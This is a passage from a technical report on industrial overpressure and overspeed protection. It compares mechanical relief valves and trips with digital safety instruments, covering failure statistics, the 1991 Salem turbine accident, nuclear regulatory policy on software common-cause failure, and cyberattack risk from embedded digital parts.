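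A mechanical stop is a collar or screw that blocks the movement of a valve's stem. On the steam valve, a stop at 40% would cap the steam flow whatever the controller commanded, including unforeseen commands from a learned controller. It would also slow every start-up. A stop can instead keep a valve from closing completely. In Marszal's hydrogen reactor, where no relief valve helps, a stop on the cooling valve could preserve some cooling after an attacker commanded the valve to close. Engineers would have to calculate whether that cooling was enough, and staff would need another valve to isolate the line.

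A centrifugal pump, which throws liquid outwards with a spinning impeller, produces its highest pressure when its outlet is shut. In one Los Alamos example that pressure is 130 psi, and the system's own 5 psi brings the total to 135. The vessel is built for 100 psi, so it needs a relief valve. It would not need one if the vessel and everything else in the system were built for at least 135 psi. This approach is harder to apply to compressors, because the pressure at which they stop delivering is generally unknown, and the laboratory assumes that it is too high.

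This limit holds only if the pump's speed is fixed. Los Alamos notes that variable frequency drives, like the one in Wightman's hypothetical attack, may reduce or remove the need for overpressure protection. That is poor advice where the concern is bad commands, because the speed limit is a setting in the drive. Pressure rises with the square of the speed, so a pump running 10% too fast would produce 157 psi instead of 130 and overpressure the stronger vessel too. Lampe and Gold suggest drives whose settings are physical switches on the case, or a motor starter that runs the pump at one speed.

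Engineers also have to add up pressure sources that act together. Los Alamos describes a heating circuit built for 125 psi, in which mains water at 60 psi feeds a pump. If the valve that regulates the mains water sticks open, a relief valve holds the supply at 90 psi and the running pump adds 40, for a total of 130. One of the laboratory's remedies is to lower the relief valve's setting to 85 psi or less. A setting of 85 psi is enough only if the pump's outlet is open. If someone also shuts the outlet, the pump adds 50 psi and the total is 135. A setting of 75 psi would protect the circuit if both faults happened together.

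Los Alamos accepts a strong enough vessel in place of a relief valve, such as equipment built for 2,500 psi connected to a 2,265 psi cylinder. The margin shrinks as the cylinder warms, because the pressure of the sealed gas rises. If the cylinder was filled to 2,265 psi at 21°C, the gas would pass 2,500 psi at around 50°C, a temperature the cylinder might reach in direct sun or near a heater.

The pressure vessel code calls this approach overpressure protection by system design. Henry, in *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design*, writes that industry used it long before the code included it, and that refiners and chemical companies have used instruments as part of overpressure protection. A vessel with no relief valve may therefore be relying on thick steel or on a programmable trip, and a cyberattack could defeat the trip but not the steel.

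## How often do these devices fail when they are needed?

Some failures of protective devices are easy to notice, such as when a relief valve leaks or opens too early and vapour escapes. But a valve that has stuck shut looks the same as a working one while the pressure is normal, because both stay closed. The plant can run for years with this hidden failure until a proof test or an overpressure reveals it.

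### Why the test interval matters

Suppose a relief valve sticks shut at a constant rate of λ failures a year. Staff test it every T years and restore it to perfect condition each time. The chance that it has stuck by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when the number is small. That chance is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one. A demand can come at any moment, so the useful figure is the average:

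average probability of failure on demand = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT ÷ 2

A device that fails 0.004 times a year and is tested every five years has an average probability of 0.01 of failing when needed, the figure used for the cooled reactor's relief valve. If it is tested every ten years, the probability is 0.02.

Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014) set out the formula's generous assumptions in *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg*: the plant has chosen the right valve, installed it in working order, tested it on time and never left it in service long enough to age. They treat the result as a goal and warn that it may give plants without their own failure records a false sense of safety.

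Some valves are already stuck on the day staff install them. *Analysis of Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2008), a study of records from three large companies, set out to estimate only failures in service but ended up considering failures at installation as well. Stainless steel discs can stick to stainless steel seats, and Bukowski and colleagues put the share of new valves stuck shut in this way at 0.8% for one vulnerable type. If *q* is the share of valves that start out stuck or stick soon afterwards, then

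average probability of failure on demand ≈ *q* + (1 − *q*) × λT ÷ 2

With *q* = 0.008, the valve tested every five years fails when needed with an average probability of 0.018 instead of 0.01. Testing it twice as often lowers that only to 0.013, because every reinstalled valve starts with the same 0.8% risk of failing.

Tests can also miss faults. Suppose the five-year test reveals nine faults in ten, and the others stay hidden until a complete overhaul after 20 years. The average is then 0.9 × 0.004 × 5 ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 0.004 × 20 ÷ 2, or 0.013. The faults that the test misses account for nearly a third of this risk.

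Wear breaks the assumption of a constant rate, because a corroded valve is more likely to fail next year than a new one. Engineers often use the Weibull distribution instead:

chance of having failed by time t = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η sets the time scale, and β sets how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1. While the chance of failure is small, its average over a test interval T is (T/η)^β ÷ (β + 1). With β = 2, doubling the interval quadruples the average, whereas with a constant rate it would only double. If β is above 1, a plant that estimates a constant rate from short intervals and then extends them will underestimate the risk.

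### From failed valves to accidents

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the number of demands a year by the average probability of failure on demand. If the pressure reaches the relief valve's set point once in ten years and the valve's average probability of failure is 0.01, the vessel bursts about once in 1,000 years.

The multiplication goes wrong when demands are frequent compared with tests, because a demand also reveals a stuck valve. One stuck valve can cause only one burst before someone replaces it, so there cannot be more bursts than valve failures. If D is the number of demands a year, and demands arrive at random, a better estimate is λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ DT]. For a valve with 0.004 failures a year and five-year tests, the two estimates compare as follows:

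| Demands a year | Bursts a year, simple formula | Bursts a year, better estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00085 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0039 |

*Estimated SIL Levels and Risk Comparisons for Relief Valves* (Mitchell, Gross and Harris, 2012) applies a common rule that allows the simple formula when inspections are at least twice as frequent as demands. One demand in ten years with five-year tests only just meets the rule, and the simple formula's result is then about 17% too high. At ten demands a year, testing more often barely helps unless the tests come more often than the demands, so the plant needs a more reliable valve or fewer demands. This matters if a new controller runs the process closer to its limits.

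Both estimates treat demands and valve failures as unrelated. Even without an attacker, a demand and a failure can be linked if a sticky residue both blocks the outlet and glues the relief valve shut.

### What technicians found in used valves

Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear site in South Carolina, has its own workshop for relief valves, where technicians mount each used valve on a test stand and raise the pressure until the valve opens. The site counts a valve as failed if it needs at least 1.3 times its set pressure to open, and as stuck shut if it needs at least 1.5 times.

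Mitchell and colleagues analysed tests from 2003 to 2011 of 935 used valves, which had spent an average of 3.9 years in service. Twenty-two (2.4%) had failed, including 12 (1.3%) that were stuck shut. The worst valve opened at 3.41 times its set pressure, which would be 34 bar on the steam vessel.

Those percentages describe valves at the end of their time in service. The average probability of failure over the interval is lower. For valves in air, gas and steam, the Weibull model estimated it at 0.60%. The constant-rate formula gave 0.97%, because it assumes that failures are spread evenly over the interval, when most come late. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few failures. For a valve left in service for five years, the Weibull model gave a 2.5% chance of having failed, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 4.1%.

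A valve that works on the test stand may still fail in the plant. To allow for this, Mitchell and colleagues used a correction from API RP 581, a guide to risk-based inspection from the American Petroleum Institute. It gives a valve that passes the test a 98.6% chance of having worked in the plant, and a valve that fails the test an 88.6% chance of having failed there. So

probability in the plant = 0.886 × *b* + 0.014 × (1 − *b*)

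where *b* is the probability from bench tests. With *b* = 0.0060, the result is 0.019, about twice the customary 0.01. Even if no valve ever failed on the bench, the result would be 0.014. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that relief valves cannot reach safety integrity level 2, the second of four steps on the usual reliability scale, which requires an average below 0.01.

Nearly three-quarters of that 0.019 comes from the assumed 1.4%, and the rest from valves that failed at Savannah River. The true figure could be higher or lower. Savannah River tests every valve before installing it, and most of the 935 handled air or gases such as nitrogen. Valves at a refinery with dirty, corrosive fluids and less careful testing could fail considerably more often.

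Bukowski and colleagues looked at 195 later and overlapping tests from the same site and found 13 valves stuck shut, or 6.7%. They had deliberately chosen a type prone to sticking, small low-pressure valves with stainless steel seats and discs, so the figure does not apply to relief valves in general. Bukowski and Gross (2010) investigated 44 failures from a set of more than 5,600 tests, but these were only some of the failures, so dividing 44 by 5,600 does not give a failure rate.

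Two of the 13 valves had no corrosion. Their steel surfaces had stuck together, and once the first lift broke the bond, the valves opened within 2 psi of their set pressure three times in a row. A technician who worked such a valve loose before recording the first lift would have passed it. Bukowski, Gross and colleagues (2015) report in *Effects of Seat Width on Development of Adhesions* that these bonds form in about half of new valves of this type, though most are evidently too weak to keep the valve shut.

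Another valve stuck twice, opening at 2.4 times its set pressure in 2004 and 3.2 times in 2007. It had passed its test when new, and after the 2007 test it again qualified to return to service without repair. The staff took it apart anyway because of its history and found that someone had assembled it with the wrong spring.

### Valves that open at the wrong pressure

A relief valve can also drift from its set pressure without sticking. Lochbaum (2015), in *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief*, collected cases from American nuclear plants for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. He chose them as examples of trouble, so they are weak evidence of how common it is.

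At Browns Ferry Unit 3, workers removed all 13 valves for testing in 2010, and 8 needed significantly more pressure to open than the plant's safety studies assumed. At Susquehanna Unit 2 in 2009, 3 of 12 opened too early, one at 1,123 psi instead of 1,175. All the faulty valves at each plant had drifted in the same direction. Lochbaum takes this as a strong sign of a shared cause, which means a dozen valves provide less backup than their number suggests. A valve that opens somewhat late may still protect the vessel if the designers left enough margin.

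Some nuclear relief valves also have an actuator that opens them on command from the control room. At Pilgrim, operators tried three times to open one valve this way in 2013 and saw no response. Workers replaced the sensor that should have detected the flow but did not investigate the valve. In January 2015 another valve failed to open on command. Both valves had worked at high pressure in an outside test facility, so the failures are evidence about opening on command at reduced pressure, not about whether the spring would have yielded at the set pressure. Workers can test the command with the valve in place, but they normally have to remove the valve to test its opening pressure.

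### The Salem turbine, 9 November 1991

Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey was running at full power while operators did a monthly test of the turbine's mechanical protection. To test it without stopping the plant, an operator held a lever on the front of the turbine in the test position. This isolated the oil system through which the mechanical overspeed trip acts and disabled 12 other trip signals. Three solenoid valves remained to protect the turbine. One was meant to trip it whenever the reactor shut down, and the other two were meant to cut off steam at 103% of normal speed.

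Ornstein reconstructs what happened next:

1. The operators had just completed the test successfully when the oil pressure dropped for a second and a half. Debris may have blocked a small opening, or the operator's lever may have slipped.
2. The reactor protection system read the drop as a turbine trip and shut the reactor down. The steam valves started to close. The emergency solenoid valve received its signal and did not move.
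3. The oil pressure recovered, and the steam valves began to reopen. A pressure switch that should have registered the trip had the wrong setting, so the control system reopened its valves too.
4. Thirty seconds after the trip signal, the generator disconnected from the grid, as its designers intended. About 11 seconds later the steam stop valves were open, with no load to hold the turbine back.
5. At 103% speed the control system signalled the other two solenoid valves, and both stuck. The operator was still holding the lever, so the mechanical trip could not act.

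The turbine reached about 2,900 rpm, 60% above its normal 1,800. Blades tore through a steel casing 1¼ inches thick, and some fragments landed more than 100 yards away. Vibration broke the seals that held hydrogen coolant in the generator, and the hydrogen exploded and set fire to lubricating oil. The reactor's safety systems kept working and no radioactivity escaped. One security officer inhaled smoke. Estimates of the repair cost ranged from $100 million to $600 million.

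All three solenoid valves were the same model and used the same hydraulic fluid. The fluid had attacked the rubber seals inside them, and the debris jammed the moving parts. The routine test of the two overspeed valves could not have revealed one stuck valve, because operators tested them together and the test passed if either worked.

Three weeks earlier the pair had failed even that test. Staff did not believe that both valves could be stuck, so they decided the test procedure was wrong and started the turbine. They had also postponed replacing the valves that spring, although similar valves had jammed at Salem's other unit in 1990.

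The mechanical trip might still have saved the turbine. The operator would have had several seconds to release the lever, but the speed gauge beside it had been out of use since 1986.

Westinghouse, the turbine's manufacturer, had estimated the chance of fragments leaving the casing at about 2 in 10 million a year. It assumed good maintenance and tests that would find each failed part. American nuclear plants had by then run Westinghouse turbines for about 800 turbine-years, so one such accident suggests a chance of roughly 1 in 800 a year. One accident is weak evidence, but the lower end of Ornstein's 90% confidence interval is still about 300 times Westinghouse's estimate.

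### Other plants had the same faults

After Salem, Westinghouse asked the owners of roughly 250 turbines about their solenoid valves. About a fifth replied. They reported 38 cases of sticking in the type of valve that had failed at Salem and none in a different design. Ten of the 38 came from one power station.

At Waterford Unit 3 in Louisiana, the staff changed their procedure to test each valve separately. The first valve they tried was stuck. The second worked, as they had hoped. If it had failed too, they would have wondered, like the staff at Salem, whether to blame the valves or the new test.

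In April 1992, the turbine at St. Lucie Unit 2 in Florida failed to trip when operators shut down the reactor, even though the plant had replaced its valves before that run and cared for its hydraulic fluid at least as well as Westinghouse recommended. Dirt had blocked the emergency solenoid valve, and a relay in another trip circuit had a loose connection and burned contacts. The dirt probably came from new filters that the plant had installed to keep moisture out of the fluid. The turbine reached only 1,850 rpm before an operator stopped it by hand.

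Staff at Comanche Peak in Texas misinterpreted a test, as Salem's had. When the plant's automatic tester reported six faults in May 1992, they concluded that the tester was faulty and completed the test manually. They did the same two weeks later. The fault was real, and one of two loose wires had disabled part of the system that trips the turbine when the reactor shuts down.

Ornstein visited Diablo Canyon in California in January 1993 and warned the staff that a slight movement of the test lever could trip the plant. Two days later an operator moved the lever slightly during a test, and the reactor shut down from full power.

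### What a test shows and what it costs

The test procedures differ because the devices do:

| Device | How staff test it | What the test can miss | Cost or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Remove it and raise the pressure on a test stand | Blocked pipework, a closed isolation valve, a valve that is too small | A spare valve or a shutdown, and possible mistakes in refitting |
| Rupture disc | Burst other discs from the same batch, then inspect and replace the installed one on a schedule | Corrosion of the installed disc, backward fitting, pressure trapped behind it | A new disc and an opened pipe |
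| Mechanical overspeed trip | Run the turbine too fast with the generator disconnected | Stop valves that close poorly against full steam flow | Lost output, stress on the rotor, possible destruction |
| Hardwired interlock | Raise the pressure at the switch until the steam valve closes | A plugged tube between the vessel and the switch | An interruption to production, or a bypass that someone forgets to remove |

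Removing relief valves is a lot of work. Savannah River's workshop handled about 1,200 a year, according to *Validation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Time to Failure*. If 1.3% were stuck shut, as in the sample of 935, the workshop would find about 15 a year. Testing valves less often would save money, but Harris and Gross (2010) note that it should also make a stuck valve more likely. They suggest adjusting each interval between tests according to the hazard, the fluid and the cost of testing.

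Plants cannot test an installed rupture disc, because a successful test destroys it. Bursting a sample gives only a rough guide to the others, because about 300 discs would all have to burst correctly to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such discs would fail. Batches are usually far smaller, so plants have to rely on the maker's consistency over many batches. The sample also cannot show what years of corrosion do to a disc.

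Testing a mechanical overspeed trip can cause the accident the trip is meant to prevent. EPRI explains that if the electronic trip is set to trip at the same speed or lower, the owner has to disable it and then overspeed the turbine on purpose. Only the device under test and an operator with a manual switch are then left to stop the turbine. Insurers estimated that half of all catastrophic overspeeds at power plants happened when such tests failed.

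That proportion is plausible given how often trips are tested. If a turbine overspeeds once in 20 years outside of tests and staff test the trip every 18 months, about 13 of every 14 demands on the trip are tests. EPRI uses the insurers' estimate to argue for replacing mechanical trips with electronic ones. The estimate also supports keeping a second trip active during the test, which Ornstein recommends and some plants already did.

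Testing can also cause spurious trips. St. Lucie built a device for testing its solenoid valves one at a time, and in July 1992 a pressure pulse from the device shut the reactor down. Many American utilities asked for permission to test less often, while the turbine manufacturers insisted on frequent tests. One utility preferred paying a higher insurance premium to refurbishing its trip valves every six years.

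### Causes that disable several devices at once

Suppose a hardwired interlock has two relays in series, either of which can shut off the steam, and each has 0.004 dangerous failures a year. If staff test each relay every five years, the average chance that both have failed is (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.00013, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. (Multiplying the two relays' average chances of failure gives 0.0001, which is slightly too low because both chances peak at the same time, just before a test.) If staff test only the pair, as at Salem, one welded relay can go unnoticed until the other fails too. If they test the pair every five years but each relay separately only after 20, the average over those 20 years is about 0.0007, more than five times as high.

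Shared causes of failure can matter almost as much. If one failure in 20 disables both relays, that adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, to the chance that both fail when needed. This is nearly four times the 0.00013 chance of two separate failures in relays that staff test one by one. Testing each relay separately finds a shared fault sooner but doesn't stop it from affecting both.

In turbines, a single oil problem can disable both the control valves and their backups. At Uskmouth power station in Britain in 1956, water in an oil cooler produced fine iron oxide, and sludge jammed both the control valves and the backup trip valves. The turbine reached 170% of its normal speed and a rotor burst. Ornstein notes that another account blames deposits on the steam valves. Maintenance can also disable several valves at once. Big Rock Point, a small nuclear plant in Michigan, repacked several valves with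 a sealing material that hardened in service. The material seized two of the valves, and workers needed more than three days to drill and chisel it out.

Relief valves can also fail together from a shared cause. Two identical valves on one vessel are exposed to the same corrosive vapour, come from the same workshop and may contain the same wrong part. If both connect to the vessel through one pipe, a plug of solid material or a closed isolation valve in that pipe blocks both. A rupture disc on a separate connection protects better against such causes than a second relief valve of the same kind.

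### How much "cannot be hacked" is worth

An attacker cannot command a spring-loaded relief valve to stay shut, but at the estimated failure probability of 0.019, it fails to open on about 1 demand in 50. For the cooled reactor, where an attack removes the other protection once in 100 years, this raises the expected frequency of a burst from once in 10,000 years to about once in 5,200. The valve still makes a burst from such an attack about 50 times less likely.

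If one failure in 20 affects both a valve and a second valve of the same kind, the chance that neither opens is about 0.0013. That is roughly 15 times better than one valve, compared with 50 times better if the failures were independent. A second device that fails for different reasons could do better.

These figures cover only valves that fail to open. They leave out valves that are too small for the conditions an attacker can create, and valves behind a closed or blocked pipe. At Salem, the mechanical overspeed trip had just passed its test and no message could have altered it, but it did nothing because someone was holding a lever. The operators of a plant that relies on such a device need to know who can disable it by hand, how anyone would notice, and what protects the plant while it is disabled.

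## Why are plants replacing mechanical protection with digital devices?

A mechanical overspeed trip gives no sign of its condition until someone tests it, which is why the operator at Salem was holding a lever. A digital trip can check itself continuously and raise an alarm when a part fails, and technicians can test most of it while the plant runs. Plants also want more accurate trip points and fewer spurious trips. But whether a digital trip acts depends on software, which someone may be able to change remotely.

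### From a spinning weight to three speed sensors

According to EPRI, many power stations relied on mechanical trips because the electronic trips available when the stations were new were unreliable. The modern replacement uses a toothed iron wheel on the turbine shaft. Each tooth produces a voltage pulse as it passes a magnetic probe, and the electronics count the pulses to measure the speed. EPRI prefers three probes feeding separate channels, each with its own power supply. Each channel compares the speed with the limit, and if at least two channels detect overspeed, the system cuts the current to the solenoid valves. The steam stop valves then close as they did with the mechanical trip.

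If one probe fails, the other two outvote it and an alarm sounds, so the turbine keeps generating power and stays protected. To test a channel, technicians take it out of the vote and feed it a false signal just above the limit. Either of the other two channels can trip the turbine during the test.

A full test of a digital device still has to close the stop valves, but staff can temporarily lower the limit and trip the turbine at its normal speed instead of running it too fast. The insurers estimate that half of all catastrophic overspeeds happened during tests that ran the turbine too fast. Digital devices are also more accurate. EPRI cites a tolerance of 1% for speed probes, or about 20 rpm at a limit of 1,980 rpm, whereas the spinning weight can be off by 50 rpm.

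By 2006 the three large turbine makers that EPRI consulted had stopped fitting mechanical trips to new machines. Two large insurers also preferred electronic trips, and one said that plants could remove the mechanical system.

Better diagnostics can also prevent spurious trips. Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, reviewed 96 shutdowns of American reactors that a better design might have prevented. Reactor protection systems caused 16, mostly during testing or maintenance. In five cases, part of the system had already tripped without anyone knowing, so a routine test of another part supplied the remaining vote and shut the reactor down. An automatic warning could have prompted staff to repair the first fault before the test. Electronics are not always more reliable, though. Feedwater controls caused about a quarter of the 96 shutdowns,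 mostly through failed electronic components, and Quinn and colleagues propose adding a second set of controls.

Industry standards are meant to keep the new trips separate from ordinary control. API 670, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for machinery protection, calls for a dedicated overspeed system that shares no components with the control system, according to Operations Engineer's *Preventing overspeeds*. It also calls for three measuring circuits with two-out-of-three voting. Digital Refining reports that the fifth edition requires physical separation between turbine control and turbine safety, partly because someone might change the controller and interfere with the trip. The same edition added response-time requirements, and Turbomachinery Magazine describes devices that measure the response time from sensor to trip valve and raise an alarm if it is too long. Those articles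 describe earlier editions, but the current one, the American Petroleum Institute's *Machinery Protection Systems* (2025), still covers overspeed.

Response times matter because the stop valves are the least reliable part of overspeed protection. EPRI cites a survey of 552 emergency shutdown valves in process plants that found 127 critical failures, including 75 leaks and 46 cases in which the valve did not move. The 2003 edition of API 612, a steam turbine standard, required at least two solenoid valves, but extra solenoids do not help if the stop valve itself has seized.

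EPRI regards the fault tolerance of a digital system as a built-in backup. The nuclear insurer NEIL similarly credited plants with a backup if their trip system was double or triple redundant. This is reasonable for a broken probe or a dead power supply, but much weaker for software. As with the Triconex controllers, voting does not protect against a defect that all three channels share. EPRI accepts that careful development can reduce such failures but not eliminate them. It also considers human error the most likely cause of a catastrophe if users can change the trip speed, and wants a physical key or similar control on the test mode. For cybersecurity, it asks that the settings be protected "to the level desired by the plant owner".

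Owners have to maintain the old weight or remove it. If they left it in place untested, it could still fly out by mistake and unbalance the rotor or trip the plant.

An electronic trip doesn't have to be programmable, however. EPRI describes an analog circuit that turns the pulses into a voltage and compares it with a set value. Three such circuits could vote on whether to trip, and technicians could test each one with a false signal. The plant would lose most of the self-diagnosis, but commands couldn't change the trip speed if the only way to change it were to adjust or replace a component.

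### From a relief valve to shut-off valves

Instrumented pressure protection also replaces a mechanical device with sensors, logic and valves. On the steam vessel, three pressure transmitters could vote at 9 bar and close two fast valves in series on the steam line. This system shuts off the steam supply instead of releasing excess pressure as a relief valve does, so nothing goes to the flare.

Henry's *Overpressure by System Design* lists the attractions of instrumented protection for oil companies. They can install fewer and smaller relief devices and a smaller flare, or avoid costly upgrades to an existing flare. Instruments can also work where a relief valve cannot, for example in fluids that would plug it. The drawbacks are frequent testing and the risk that a spurious trip stops a large part of the plant.

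American rules took some time to catch up with this practice. ASME first gave permission in Code Case 2211, an official supplement to its pressure vessel code, in August 1996. A guidance document, WRC Bulletin 498, followed in 2005. The rules entered the code itself in 2008 as paragraph UG-140, and Henry reports that most of them moved to Section XIII, Part 13 in 2023. Part 13 covers both vessels whose pressure cannot exceed the limit and vessels that depend on instruments. For the second group, the main conditions are:

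- The plant's owner, not the vessel's manufacturer, makes the decision, and local authorities may have to approve it.
- An experienced team that includes operators studies the causes of overpressure, and the person in charge of the vessel signs the results.
- No credible event may take the pressure above 116% of the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure, adjusted for temperature. That is 11.6 bar on a 10 bar vessel.
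- Normal operation stays within the maximum itself, and any overpressure is obvious enough for operators or instruments to act on it.
- The vessel is not used only for steam, air or hot water, unless that service is critical to preventing a dangerous release or similar harm.
- The owner analyses the reliability of the instruments and shows that any worse overpressure is too unlikely to count as credible.

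Henry's article gives the bulletin's frequency threshold as once in 10,000 years, but his slides give it as once in 100,000. The bulletin also recommends letting companies accept more frequent events if the consequences are mild, and Henry thinks much of the confusion comes from this recommendation. A company's risk table may show that a minor overpressure needs no safeguard, but Henry warns owners not to omit a relief valve on that basis where one is practical. API 521, the American Petroleum Institute's standard on pressure relief, reserves instruments for cases where a relief device is "impractical". That word leaves room for judgement, because the examples include reducing the number and size of relief vents.

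Smaller relief systems are particularly vulnerable to attack. Engineers can design a smaller flare if they assume that trips will stop several vessels from venting at once. An attacker who disables the trips and then upsets all those vessels could send the flare more gas than it was built to handle. The relief valves would open, but high pressure in the shared pipe could limit their flow. A single relief valve is also vulnerable if engineers made it smaller because they relied on a trip to prevent the worst inflow.

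### The cooled reactor without its valve

For the cooled reactor, suppose the owner replaces the relief valve with instruments that stop the reaction, for example by injecting a chemical. The valve failed on 1 demand in 100. The instruments fail on 1 in 1,000, the minimum performance that API 521 suggests where a company has no risk criteria of its own. The expected frequency of a burst from random faults falls from once in a million years to once in ten million, provided the plant tests the instruments as often as its calculations assume.

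Without the valve, however, every attack that stops the coolant and defeats the programmable layers bursts the reactor, instead of 1 in 100. If *a* is the number of such attacks a year, the digital option is safer overall when

0.0000001 + *a* < 0.000001 + 0.01 × *a*

This gives a break-even rate of about 0.0000009 a year, or one attack in 1.1 million years. If the valve fails on 1.9% of demands, the estimate based on Savannah River's tests, the break-even rate is still only about one attack in 550,000 years. Nobody can show that attacks on a particular plant are that rare.

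The comparison changes if an attacker who has beaten the first safety system may be unable to beat the second. Let *h* be the chance that the attacker can also beat the new instruments. The new instruments then fail under attack with probability *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.001.

| Chance of defeating the new instruments (*h*) | Digital option is safer if attacks are rarer than |
|---|---|
| 100% | once in 1.1 million years |
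| 10% | once in 100,000 years |
| 2% | once in 12,000 years |
| 1% | once in 1,100 years |
| 0.9% or less | any rate |

Isolation lowers *h*. The new instruments would need their own sensors and logic, no network connection, and a computer that staff use only to program them. Using different hardware and software also helps, because malware written for one maker's controller won't normally run on another's. If *h* is 4.3%, the figure Tantawy and colleagues used for entry through a compromised control system, the break-even rate is about one attack in 38,000 years. Getting *h* below 0.9% is possible, especially with fixed analog circuits, but would be hard to prove for any device that can be reprogrammed.

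The same 0.9% matters even if nobody attacks. The tenfold improvement assumes that the old safety system and the new instruments fail independently. If they use the same type of controller, and 1 in 20 failures of the old system also disables the new instruments, random faults would burst the reactor about five times as often as with the relief valve.

The owner can also keep a full-sized valve and add the instruments. The instruments would handle most upsets, so the valve would seldom have to open, and it would still be available if an attacker disabled the instruments. The owner would give up the savings on relief equipment, but this is the better arrangement for a reactor whose failure could kill people.

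### The nuclear rule on common software failure

American nuclear regulators have worried for more than thirty years that one software defect could stop several safety systems at once. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy that required a different means of performing a safety function if such a failure could disable it. According to Nuclear News (2021), a National Research Council committee commissioned by the agency found such failures credible and the policy's basic position on diversity appropriate. NRC slides show that the agency reaffirmed the policy in 2009 after industry proposed using risk information to do without diverse backups.

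The position has since softened. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk analysis to justify their defences, even without a diverse automatic backup. According to an NRC document on the proposal, this could apply to equipment of high safety significance. The commissioners approved the proposal, with edits, in *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (NRC, 2023), released on 25 May 2023.

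The edited text of NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* still requires applicants to analyse each possible common failure. They may show that they can prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that it contributes little to risk. If the failure is significant and they cannot show that other measures are adequate, they must provide a diverse means of protection. The control room must also have independent, diverse controls for operating critical safety functions by hand, unless the applicant justifies another approach. NRC released revised instructions for its reviewers in May 2024.

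Supporters argue that modern analysis can deal with software failure and that other industries already rely on software in safety-critical equipment. That may be right for defects that developers can look for, but it is less convincing for attacks, because a risk analysis needs an estimate of their frequency, which is hard to make. The policy also offers limited guidance on protection from attackers, because a diverse backup may be another digital system. A second maker's controller might not share the first one's defects but could still be reachable from the same network. A relief valve or a fixed relay circuit addresses both the shared defects and the network access.

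The rules may change again. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the main engineering standard for reactor safety systems (NRC, 2025), and in July 2026 it proposed a wider overhaul of licensing that would use more risk analysis (NRC, 2026).

### Digital parts that nobody asked for

Owners know when they replace an overspeed weight or a relief valve with a digital device, but they may not notice when a switch, relay or valve positioner becomes digital. These parts are often replaced during ordinary maintenance, when the old model wears out and its successor contains a small processor running firmware.

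Digital devices are often better than the parts they replace. Quinn, Mauck and colleagues (2014), in *Digital Actuator Technology*, found digital actuators more accurate than analog ones, easier to set up and cheaper to maintain, with built-in diagnostics that can warn of a coming failure. Nuclear plants had been slow to adopt them, partly because of the rules on common software failure and partly because installing a new analog part avoids the cost of a design change. Quinn and colleagues consider this a missed opportunity and note that analog parts may not always be available.

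Some plants have acquired digital parts without noticing. NRC's *Embedded Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems* (2016) warns that purchased safety equipment, such as time-delay relays, circuit breakers, pumps, valve actuators and emergency generators, may contain digital devices that the procurement documents never mention. If redundant equipment uses the same device, one defect could disable all of it, even if the safety logic upstream sends the right command.

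At Beaver Valley Unit 2, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, staff replaced electromechanical timer relays with microprocessor versions in the equipment that connects loads to the emergency diesel generators. The new relays then failed from a common cause. The plant's checks before use had not adequately represented the relays' operating conditions.

Network connections can introduce faults that the original equipment could not have had. On 19 August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 manually shut down the reactor after losing both recirculation pumps. Heavy traffic on the plant's computer network, probably from a faulty controller in a water treatment system, had caused the pumps' variable frequency drives to malfunction. The technology the plant started up with in 1977 could not fail in this way.

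A device with a processor is open to attack when it can also accept settings. A timer with permanent firmware and no way to receive messages may have a hidden defect, but an attacker cannot send it a command, so this report does not count it as programmable.

The steam vessel's hardwired interlock could lose its immunity in three ordinary steps:

1. The pressure switch wears out and its maker no longer sells it. The buyer orders the listed successor, an electronic switch with the same fitting, the same contacts and a trip point that a technician sets on a small keypad.
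2. Some years later that switch fails too. The next model also accepts settings through its signal wires, and nobody uses the feature.
3. The maintenance department installs a system that reads every instrument from one office. The system can write settings as well as read them.

Plants can lose a layer of mechanical protection without anyone deciding to remove it, because each purchase looks like a replacement in kind, which American process safety rules exempt from formal change review. After a digital device replaces a mechanical pressure switch, for example, the interlock still trips at 9 bar in every test and the drawing still shows a pressure switch, but an intruder in the maintenance system can now set the trip at 15 bar.

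Buyers can catch much of this if they know what to ask for. The NRC tells plants to make suppliers identify embedded digital devices and document their quality. For a protective device, the purchase order could also include the three-part test for non-programmable devices. If the old device passed and the new one fails, the plant should treat the purchase as a design change and send it to the people who did the hazard study. They might accept the new device if a physical switch disconnects the circuit for writing settings. A switch that relies on the firmware to block changes is weaker, as the Triconex key showed.

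A plant should review new connections as well as new devices, because the third step in the example did not change any part of the interlock. After installation, technicians can try to change the trip point from the control and maintenance systems. If they fail, that is useful evidence that those systems can't change it, although an attacker may know a command that the technicians don't.

Purchasing rules and change reviews will not catch a defect that the supplier has missed. They also do little about devices already in service, so staff have to go into the plant and check model numbers and wiring against the drawings.

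## Which accidents can relief devices and interlocks not prevent?

Some accidents can happen even when a plant's relief valves and interlocks are all mechanical, large enough and in working order. Each device responds to one quantity at one place and does one thing. That can keep a steam vessel from bursting, but some harm cannot be detected by measuring a single quantity, some happens too fast for the device to stop, and some is caused by the device's own action.

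### Damage with no limit to cross

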